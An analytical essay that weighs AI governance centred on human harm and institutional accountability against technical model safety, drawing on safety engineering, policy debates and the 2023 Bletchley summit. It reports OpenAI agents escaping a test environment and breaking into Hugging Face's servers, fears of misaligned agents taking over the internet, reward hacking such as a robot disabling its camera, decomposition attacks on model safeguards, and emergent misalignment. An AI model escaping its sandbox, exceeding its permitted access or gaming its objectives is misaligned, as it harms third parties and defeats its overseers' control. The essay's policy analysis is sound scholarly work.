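# Whether AI governance should target human safety or system safety

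## What the two positions are and where they came from

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and public agencies through which societies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who work on it disagree about what it should aim at. For example, if a hospital's AI passes every test and patients are still harmed, they disagree about what the regulator should have regulated.

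*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of a machine-learning model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they did not see that their choice of measure concealed it, and testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed it.

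One answer is that the regulator should have looked beyond the model at who chose cost as the measure, who in the hospital could have objected, and what a patient denied care could do about it. The other is that the tests were bad. A regulator that required the model's scores to be compared with actual illness, broken down by race, could have caught the fault before the model was used on any patient. Both answers fit the facts of the case, which is partly why the dispute has lasted.

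Supporters of the human-safety position think governance should target harm to people and the institutions responsible for it, with the AI system treated as one cause among several. They are especially concerned with social harm, such as discrimination, lost income or services, surveillance, manipulation and concentrated power. They want institutional accountability, which is an organisation's duty to explain its decisions, accept outside judgment and provide a remedy. Supporters of the technical-safety position think governance should first target the behaviour and capabilities of AI systems. They argue that nobody can protect people from a powerful system that nobody has tested, understood or constrained.

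Much of the argument depends on how much one counts as part of the system. A model is the trained network alone. An AI system is one or more models plus the software around them, such as an interface, filters and tools. A sociotechnical system is an AI system together with its users, its operators, the people it affects, and the organisations and rules that govern its use. In the hospital, the model computes a risk score and the AI system displays it on a screen. The sociotechnical system also includes the nurse who reads the screen, the manager who bought the product, the patient and the law on discrimination. Some writers use these terms differently. Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement, including procurement and office culture, so their claims about AI systems may well be claims about hospitals.

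### Two meanings of "system safety"

The term "system safety" can mislead because it has two meanings. People who set it against human safety usually mean technical safety, the property of a model or AI system that it behaves as intended and resists misuse. In the older engineering sense, Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, defines it as the management of hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them. The system she means is the whole sociotechnical system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes her as including political and social processes, the attitudes of managers, the licensing of critical employees, the effect of the legal system on accident investigations, and public sentiment.

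Leveson's discipline therefore mostly supports the human-safety position, despite its name. Dobbe drew on it to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of AI risks by 96 experts, for treating safety as a problem with mainly technical solutions.

On the technical side, alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend. In red teaming, testers attack a model or AI system to try to make it misbehave. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in software, whether or not anyone wants it to.

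### Separate lines of research

Safety engineering took shape in the twentieth century as aircraft, power stations and weapons grew too complex for engineers to make safe one part at a time. Software added new hazards. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured several patients while operators and regulators, overconfident in its design, discounted the incidents. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) finds that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity all build in redundancy, monitor continuously, and pair technical standards with rules that change as evidence comes in. She would treat AI the same way.

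Many AI researchers doubt that inherited safety methods are enough. Conventional software safety assumes that a person explicitly wrote the instructions that control the machine. In a large neural network, an optimisation process produces those instructions and stores them as numerical weights that nobody can read. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore concludes that older methods carry over only in part.

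*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gave this worry a research programme. Its six authors were then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for finishing its task may knock over a vase because that is quicker, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. The paper sorts such problems, all of which call for a better-designed learner, by where the design went wrong: the wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to check often, or poor training data and a badly managed learning process.

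"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and economic policy separately as related problems, strongly supporting work on all of them but leaving it to others. This division of labour largely persisted. Research on alignment and related problems grew, and according to Kasirzadeh, the yearly number of peer-reviewed papers on AI safety has risen steadily since 2016.

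Research on algorithmic discrimination started from systems that governments and firms were already using on people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that in predictive policing, engineers can adjust a model until its outputs meet a mathematical definition of fairness. But officers still use their discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police, and those arrests become the data for the next model. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud in a childcare benefits scandal in which a risk classification system played a part, and many of the families lost homes or vehicles.

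Some of these researchers challenged the technical agenda directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Deb Raji and Roel Dobbe, had been in circulation since 2020. Raji and Dobbe matched three of the 2016 problems to real cases and asked what the original framework had left out. They concluded that faults in technical components could not by themselves explain the accidents. By 2024 there was enough such work for Data & Society's reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), which opens with Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's essay "AI Safety on Whose Terms?"

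### Bletchley Park, 2023

The two camps disagreed publicly over the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that they objected to a closed-door event focused on remote existential risks, with a guest list that favoured the companies building the technology. The signatories named existing harms, including dismissal by algorithm, loan profiling by postcode and biometric surveillance. They did not dismiss future risks, but argued that dealing with present ones would lay the foundations for managing them.

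On the summit's first day, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, made the same complaint at the American embassy in London. When an elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" In the speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she defined AI safety as covering the full spectrum of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Her announcements helped both programmes. A US AI Safety Institute would write standards for testing models, and ten philanthropies would give an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

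The summit's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), leaned towards the technical side. The UK Government (2023) announced that twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to it along with the European Union. The declaration called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important. It then discussed the "frontier", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, as well as deliberate misuse and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it. Its agenda for joint work concerned frontier risk.

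Later documents narrowed the scope further. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report* series, whose first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. They reasoned that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, could cover the rest. This is a sensible way to divide up expert reports, but it leaves the best-known report in the field without the harms that the letter-writers of 2023 had listed. Britain's AI Safety Institute has also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

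### September 2026

The dispute resumed in 2026, this time after an actual incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon reported incidents of their own. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in early September two former Anthropic safety researchers complained publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention.

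On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper and by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the entire internet. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first measure. Amodei added that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded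 favourably.

Critics answered within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid harms already known, and noted that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing. Her criticism concerns the effect of the warnings, and leaves open whether the executives believed them and whether they are true. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, went further. He argued that catastrophes tend to be system failures in which small faults combine, so spending years on a future disaster while leaving present faults uncorrected has made that disaster more likely. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, asked what AI was doing to people and their rights "right now".

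Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more willing to agree with Amodei. He accepted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he rejected the idea that the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the disagreement is about

Hardly anyone holds either position in pure form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) is about technical research, and many of its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, are technical researchers. Yet it states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held to account. Amodei, who set out principles for legislation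 in November, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the societies that govern AI as well as on the people who build it. On the other side, Kroll and colleagues come closer than most to a pure position, since they reject questions about risk "from AI" as such and ask only how harm arises in particular organisations. But they too grant that a responsible design needs robust models that do well on benchmarks.

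The remaining disagreement is over priority, duty and money. A regulator with a small staff has to decide whether to start with the developer's test results or the hospital's complaints file. When a patient is harmed, someone has to answer for it, and the developer, the hospital and the state each have reasons to prefer that it be one of the others. Millar objects that people worried about extinction have pushed for research on it to be funded ahead of research on other risks. Lennard suspects that largely the same people profit from the AI boom and from investment in AI safety.

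This dispute overlaps only partly with the one between those who worry about present harm and those who worry about distant catastrophe. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* takes catastrophic harm seriously and directs its complaint at the power of private companies. Technical work often deals with harm that is happening now. The Singapore contributors want developers to filter child abuse images out of training data and to remove models' ability to "undress" people in photographs. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. To help avert a catastrophe, Amodei proposes an institutional check. He wants outside evaluators placed inside the companies, an idea he took from bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's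 own staff.

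## The argument that a model cannot be safe on its own

A safety engineer who is told that a model is safe is likely to ask where and for whom, because the engineer sees safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system, of which the model is one part. If this view is right, a regulator who examines only models can run excellent tests and still learn too little about whether anybody will get hurt. How far it is right depends partly on what "safety" means, and people who work on AI use the word in at least three ways.

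### Three uses of the word

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, gives the engineering definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide was written by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025, so drafters still work from this definition.

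On these terms, the same product can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. A factory can train its workers and make them wear protective equipment, but a household usually can't. The two bodies therefore tell drafters to start with the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then consider the intended use and any foreseeable misuse, and only then look for hazards. This is quick for a kettle, but a general-purpose model has nearly everybody as a user and no obvious limit to its uses, so drafters can't complete the first step unless someone picks a particular deployment to assess.

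The two bodies also discourage the word "safe", because the public takes it to mean protected from every hazard. They advise drafters to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". An AI developer who took this advice would announce, for instance, a model that refuses requests for nerve-agent recipes, rather than a safe model.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, used a definition that focused much more on the machine. Dobbe quotes its glossary, which defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", such as dangerous information or costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. This definition treats the system as the software alone and leaves out the people who use it. Dobbe objects on practical grounds that someone who draws the boundary there will think of better filters and may never think of staff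 training, a change of protocol or a ban on one use. He also notes that parts of the definition depend on things outside that boundary. Nobody can tell from an output alone whether the setting is high-stakes, since the words "double the dose" are harmless in a novel but can kill on a hospital ward.

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), gives the broadest definition. Under its Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That covers bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as fully as terrorism and runaway agents. The conception defines a field of research rather than a property of a model, but it still matters for governance because a field's boundaries affect whose advice officials seek.

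Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their definition of AI safety against two narrower ones. Some researchers restrict the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The two philosophers point out that most technical work consists of experiments on present models, and that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which the philosophers say would exclude work that uses no engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power.

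They also claim that the broad definition would prevent the most harm, but this claim is weaker. They imagine a research community that ranks projects solely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and conclude that any other ranking would do worse. This is nearly true by definition if the community can compare a study of hiring software with a proof about power-seeking on a single scale. Specialised fields survive partly because no such scale exists, and people who share methods can at least judge one another's work.

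The Safety Conception is broad, but it omits some of what supporters of the human-safety position want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place power and legitimacy mostly outside AI safety, and they treat accountability mainly as a matter of justice for people whom AI has harmed. A developer that compensates everyone its model defamed has treated them justly, but under this definition it has not made anything safer.

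### Whether the word has stretched too far

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) apply the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep to AI safety. Haslam observed that words for harm gradually come to cover new kinds of case and milder ones. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children, but now also covers adults at work and messages online. Fearnley and Habli find that safety in AI has similarly expanded beyond its engineering focus on harm to health, property and the environment. It now also covers systemic injustice and existential risk, which are new kinds of harm, and lowered emotional wellbeing, which is a milder degree of an old one.

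Critics of the broader use of "safety" think it makes the word meaningless. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the Bletchley summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace-safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and deal with lay-offs. Fearnley and Habli also fear that a safety regulator responsible for everything would have a concept of safety too broad to use. But they do not judge the broader use good or bad overall, and they see a possible benefit in safety cases, the structured arguments that firms use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. When "safety" might mean many things, a firm has to write down which harms it has dealt with.

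The objection applies to both camps because it counts existential risk, as well as injustice, as an addition to what safety covers. Whether existential risk is an addition is debatable, since safety engineering has always centred on death, and extinction is death on the largest scale. The attempt to manage an event that has never happened is new, as is the worry that people might survive but lose control of their future.

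In any case, the objection doesn't affect the argument about models. Even if safety again meant only physical injury and property damage, it would still depend on context, because standards bodies include context in their definition of tolerable risk. Concept creep affects which harms a safety regulator should take on, and a regulator can handle much of that problem by listing the harms it covers.

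### Reliable parts and unsafe wholes

Leveson's argument starts from the difference between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, and an engineer can measure that by testing the component by itself. Safety depends on how all the components behave together in their surroundings, people included. Leveson grants that reliability was a good stand-in for safety when most accidents began with a broken part, but she argues that in systems that run on software, accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

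Dobbe applies this to AI, arguing that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition has become steadily more accurate, which allows someone who wants to persecute a group to do so more thoroughly. Aviation can safely use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

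Dobbe therefore argues that safety requirements for a model have to be derived from the system it is used in. Someone first decides what must never happen in the cockpit or the hospital, and then works out what this requires of the model. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot start this way without knowing where the model will be used. For this reason, Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler models or a different kind of solution.

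The face-recognition case refutes the view that an accurate model is a safe one, but few technical researchers hold that view. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) had already described a robot that works to specification and causes harm by breaking a vase. Technical safety also includes resistance to misuse, so the case counts less clearly against technical safety as an aim than against accuracy as a measure of safety. It does show that no amount of work on the recogniser would enable it to distinguish a decent police force from a persecuting one.

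Pilots can tolerate errors in weather forecasts because the errors are of a familiar kind and pilots have other ways of finding out about the weather. The engineer Jeffrey Snover similarly argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* that only systems can be safe or unsafe, and that asking whether a model is safe is like asking whether a hard disk is safe. A disk is dangerous if it holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records, but not if it is part of an array that copies everything across three data centres. Likewise, the same model could be used to sort pictures into hot dogs and everything else, where a mistake hurts nobody, or to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor, where a mistake could harm a patient.

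Yet the first step in Snover's own method is to learn how the component fails, which he calls the hardest step today. AI models come with what he calls "categories of concern" rather than the measured error rates that disks have. Designers can't build around a model's faults until someone has measured them, so the systems argument creates demand for the model testing that its supporters tend to play down. The disk analogy is also weaker when the component can act. Snover is right that a program able to answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however clever the model inside it, but people buy AI agents because they can do far more than that.

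Kroll and colleagues extend the argument to the evidence that companies offer for their components. Boeing wanted regulators to accept a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner, and argued that the subsystem's good performance in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in key ways that pilots were never told about. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. AI developers invite the same mistake when they test a general-purpose model once and other firms then rely on those results when they install it in products the testers never saw.

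Kroll and colleagues use the case mainly to illustrate incentives, since business pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work. Though they do not stress it, the case can also be read as one where a result from one context did not hold in another. Regulators might have found the differences if they had insisted on retesting the subsystem in the new aircraft with its pilots. On this reading, part of the remedy is more testing of the component in the setting where it will be used.

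They use Chernobyl to support the stricter claim that safe components do not add up to a safe system. By their account, investigators there found no single failed component, and the disaster came from interactions between parts that worked as designed. They also cite a security-software update that stopped a large share of the world's computers. This is an odd example, because the update was badly formatted, and most people would call that a faulty component. They give a more useful warning about large models, whose developers have combined a vast number of data sources and human decisions that outsiders can no longer inspect separately. Treating such a model as one component would wrongly suggest that there are fewer interactions to worry about.

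### What the model cannot see

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that to judge whether a request is harmful, a model needs information about how its answer will be used, which the person asking can withhold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary. It might mention a deadline on the reader's current project and ask for a click. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found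 that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false material did.

A model that has to guess will help some criminals and turn away some honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attackers use the output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which took a couple of decades to become fairly good. A company that runs its own model can also review whole accounts after the fact, and an analyst may see a pattern across hundreds of requests that isn't visible in any one of them.

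They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They also include reproducing memorised copyrighted text among the exceptions. At first they listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but they withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know who consented. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

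The correction weakens the argument considerably. A model lacks context whether the request is for a nude image or an email. But it can refuse every request for a nude without blocking much legitimate use, while refusing every request for an email would block an enormous amount. Safeguards inside a model can therefore still work without context, but they will block some legitimate requests, and how many depends on the kind of misuse.

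Some of the capability claims that supported the argument are out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models, which anyone can download and run, added little cybersecurity risk through automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They also said red teams should provide early warning of fully automated attacks, in which a model would do everything from scanning social media profiles to concealing the traces. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's servers, so nobody can now assume that a capable open model adds little risk. Their view of bioweapons rested on another estimate from that time, that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. That estimate would no longer hold if a model could coach a novice through the laboratory work, and finding out whether a model can do so requires testing it.

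As models become more capable, they can also have more context. A chatbot that drafts one email for a phishing campaign has no access to the malicious page, but an agent that runs the whole campaign builds that page itself. The argument from missing context is therefore weaker for careless attackers, though it still holds for careful ones, who can split the job into innocent-looking pieces (a decomposition attack). *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying the context from outside the model by making access to powerful capabilities depend on verified facts about the user and the circumstances. The facts need to be verified because context is of little use if an adversary can easily manipulate it, for example by typing that they are a virologist. The proposal leaves the choice of verification method to later work, though much of its value will depend on that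 choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument mainly about misuse. They thought it applied less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. That limit matters more now than in 2024. When an agent departs from its instructions, there may be no deceitful user, and the fault may lie in the model's behavior even though it has all the context it needs.

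### Where to put the safeguards

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, that other safeguards belong in the AI system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This does not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. One can intervene in a model without believing that it can be safe on its own, and they had said that aligning and red-teaming models was not useless. But O'Keefe addressed the question that regulators face, which is where to intervene.

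The engineering tradition partly supports the technical side here. ISO/IEC ranks inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. This order reflects experience that protection built into a product tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions. For an AI product, that is a reason to remove a dangerous ability from the model before relying on a filter or terms and conditions. It is equally a reason to ask whether the product needs such a capable model, which is how Dobbe comes to prefer simpler ones.

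The argument holds for good test results, which cannot show that a model is safe because safety depends on deployments that the tests left out. But bad results can show that a model is unsafe almost anywhere. If it makes sexual images of children on request, or breaks into computers that its operators told it to leave alone, a regulator can judge it unsafe while knowing very little about the customer. Technical researchers have moved some way towards accepting these limits of testing. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists system safety assessment and downstream impact assessment as research priorities separate from system evaluations.

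### An invented benefits agency

An example shows how the two kinds of safeguard combine. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, are committing fraud. It buys a model to flag suspicious claims and stops paying anyone the model flags. The model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 49,500 people. The vendor could truthfully say that the model clears 95 per cent of honest claimants, but even if it also catches every fraudster, about five in six of the people it flags are honest.

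An engineer might improve the model until it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest claimants. A lawyer might leave the model alone and require the agency to review every flag before stopping a payment. If reviewers clear 90 per cent of the wrong flags, the number of honest people who still lose their payments is as follows:

| | No review | Review that clears 90% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants | 49,500 | 4,950 |
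| Model wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants | 9,900 | 990 |

In this example, the review prevents more wrongful penalties than the better model does, but only because of the numbers chosen. A review that cleared 60 per cent of wrong flags would leave 19,800 people wrongly penalised, twice as many as the better model would without any review. In general, the number of people wrongly penalised equals the number of honest claimants, times the rate of wrong flags, times the share of wrong flags that get through review. Tests of the model can estimate the rate of wrong flags but not the share that get through review.

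The table also rests on the assumption that reviewers behave the same way with either model, and Leveson's point about interactions applies here. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who merely back up an automated system grow complacent. Reviewers found that most of the old model's flags were wrong, but only about half of the new model's are, so they may start to trust it. If the share of wrong flags that they clear drops from 90 to 50 per cent, the better model leaves 4,950 honest people without payments, exactly as many as the worse model did with careful reviewers. That would cancel the whole engineering gain, although the model would pass its tests as well as before. The interaction could also improve the results. If both models catch every fraudster, the better one sends reviewers 19,900 files instead of 59,500, so they can spend three times as long on each.

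The agency would also need to meet four conditions for controlling a process, which Dobbe takes from Leveson in his earlier chapter on system safety. Whoever is in control must have a goal that includes limits on what may happen, the power to act, a way of observing the results, and an accurate picture of the process. The agency has the power to act, but it cannot observe the results unless it finds out which of the people it penalised were honest, and its picture of the process is incomplete if it does not know what a month without money does to a family.

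The order of events matters too. If the agency stops payments before reviewing the flags, all 49,500 people lose income for a time, even with the careful reviewers, and the review only shortens the wait for those it clears. Knowing that 990 people are wrongly penalised also isn't enough to judge whether that number is tolerable, because it would be the same whether the agency repaid them within a week or let them lose their homes.

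## The argument that institutions should answer for AI harm

Supporters of the human-safety position want institutions to answer for deciding whether 990 wrongly penalised claimants is a tolerable number and for repaying those claimants, however good the model becomes. Their reasons concern who sets the limits, who takes the blame, who holds the power and what an injured person can claim. A reader can accept some of these reasons and reject others.

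### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for their models and list the safeguards they will add once a model crosses one. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for example, promises in its framework to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta itself determines.

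Singhal, a computer scientist, argues that such frameworks provide security rather than safety. In computing, security means enforcing a policy, written by a system's owner, on what the system may do. Safety in the engineering sense depends on how much risk a society will tolerate from the whole sociotechnical system. A gun in a locked cabinet is secure, he writes, but whether people get shot depends on the laws, training and norms that govern gun owners. He grants that security measures can lower risk, and says that his claim is about definitions and leaves open how well the frameworks work. His argument therefore shows that a company can set a threshold without anyone outside the company agreeing to it, but not that any company has set one in the wrong place.

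Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), use the history of nuclear power to make a similar complaint. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped invent quantitative risk analysis. He held that a technologist's job in a democracy is only to measure risk, and that letting experts decide how much risk people should bear was a sign of autocracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West find no such figures in AI developers' frameworks. They say the developers commit to showing that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but do not define "catastrophe" or give a probability.

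They also think developers have reversed the proper order. Traditionally, a society first sets a threshold, and a firm then uses a safety case to argue that its system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead derives a target from the safety case, so the public has no separate step at which to object.

Starr also gave a reason why measurement alone can't settle what is acceptable. Some people think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, though the total is the same. The invented benefits agency faces a similar choice. If 990 people go without payments for a year, they lose about 361,000 days of income in total, as do 49,500 people who go without for just over a week. But a family that could get through the week might lose its home during the year. Tests of the model help to predict how many people each policy would affect,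 but the agency can't use them to determine which policy is worse.

This is a good argument for public decisions about risk, but it is easier to apply to reactors than to frontier models. Starr could compare the risk of nuclear power with known death rates from ordinary causes. Nobody has comparable figures for loss of control, and a legislature that voted for a limit would still need experts to say whether a model met it. Khlaaf and West called such dangers speculative in April 2025, a claim that has been harder to defend since the Hugging Face break-in. Their argument is stronger for military and safety-critical equipment, their main subject, where engineers already work to numerical limits. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

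Defenders of the frameworks reply that these documents already assign duties within the company and that outsiders increasingly check the results. Singhal considers this the strongest objection to his view and accepts part of it. He agrees that a model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start, and notes that independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for developers. Anthropic's promise to give external evaluators access is a further step toward outside checks.

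But an evaluator who checks whether a company kept to its thresholds did not choose them, and the evaluator's brief may not cover the company's decisions. Domino and Weedon point out that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in excluded governance. More outside review will therefore address Singhal's complaint only if reviewers are allowed to question the limits. Until a public body sets limits, a developer that sets its own is still doing better than one that sets none.

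### Who takes the blame

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. She and her co-authors brought the argument up to date for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). On the account of blame that they use, a person is to blame for a harm if that person caused it and was at fault. Nissenbaum described four barriers to establishing this:

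- Many hands: so many people contributed to the outcome that nobody can say who caused it.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as unavoidable, so that nobody seems to be at fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine, which hides the person who should answer.
- Ownership without liability: firms own the software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for it.

Singhal thinks a trained model makes the problem of many hands worse. The people who wrote the training text, those who ranked the model's answers and those who drafted its guiding principles all shape its behaviour, and training merges their contributions into one set of weights. In an office, a colleague may catch one person's mistake, but a mistake in the instructions for ranking answers reaches every copy of the model at once.

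When responsibility is hard to trace, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, while the blame falls on a human operator who had only limited control over it.

Her main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The backup supply could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a misleading reading, concluded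 there was too much water, and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Headlines blamed human error for the accident. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. But managers had ignored persistent filter problems and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and the designers had built a control room that misled operators. She saw the same pattern in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their coverage, so it explains how blame can shift to operators but doesn't show how often it does.

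Singhal reverses the idea, arguing that frontier AI takes the blame for the people behind it. When a model is said to have "gone rogue", it has crossed a line people drew, in a situation they did not foresee, and he would call that a gap in human judgment. The coverage of the Hugging Face break-in fits his description. Domino and Weedon quote Reuters on a "rogue" agent and the BBC on "out-of-control AI", although the investigators described several human decisions about design and configuration that had contributed to the break-in. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May, two months before the company disclosed the break-in.

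However, blaming a model protects a company less than blaming a human operator does. Nobody can prosecute a model, and Singhal concedes that it absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law". A company that says its model went rogue also admits that it built something it could not control. OpenAI had to explain the incident publicly and say that it would revisit its framework.

A harder problem for Singhal is that sometimes nobody chose the behaviour. People normally trace a machine's error to its designers or owners, who control how it operates. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this does not work for machines that learn. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes his dilemma, in which society must either accept some harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines. Singhal himself cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o,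 an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, though the code contained no instruction to do so.

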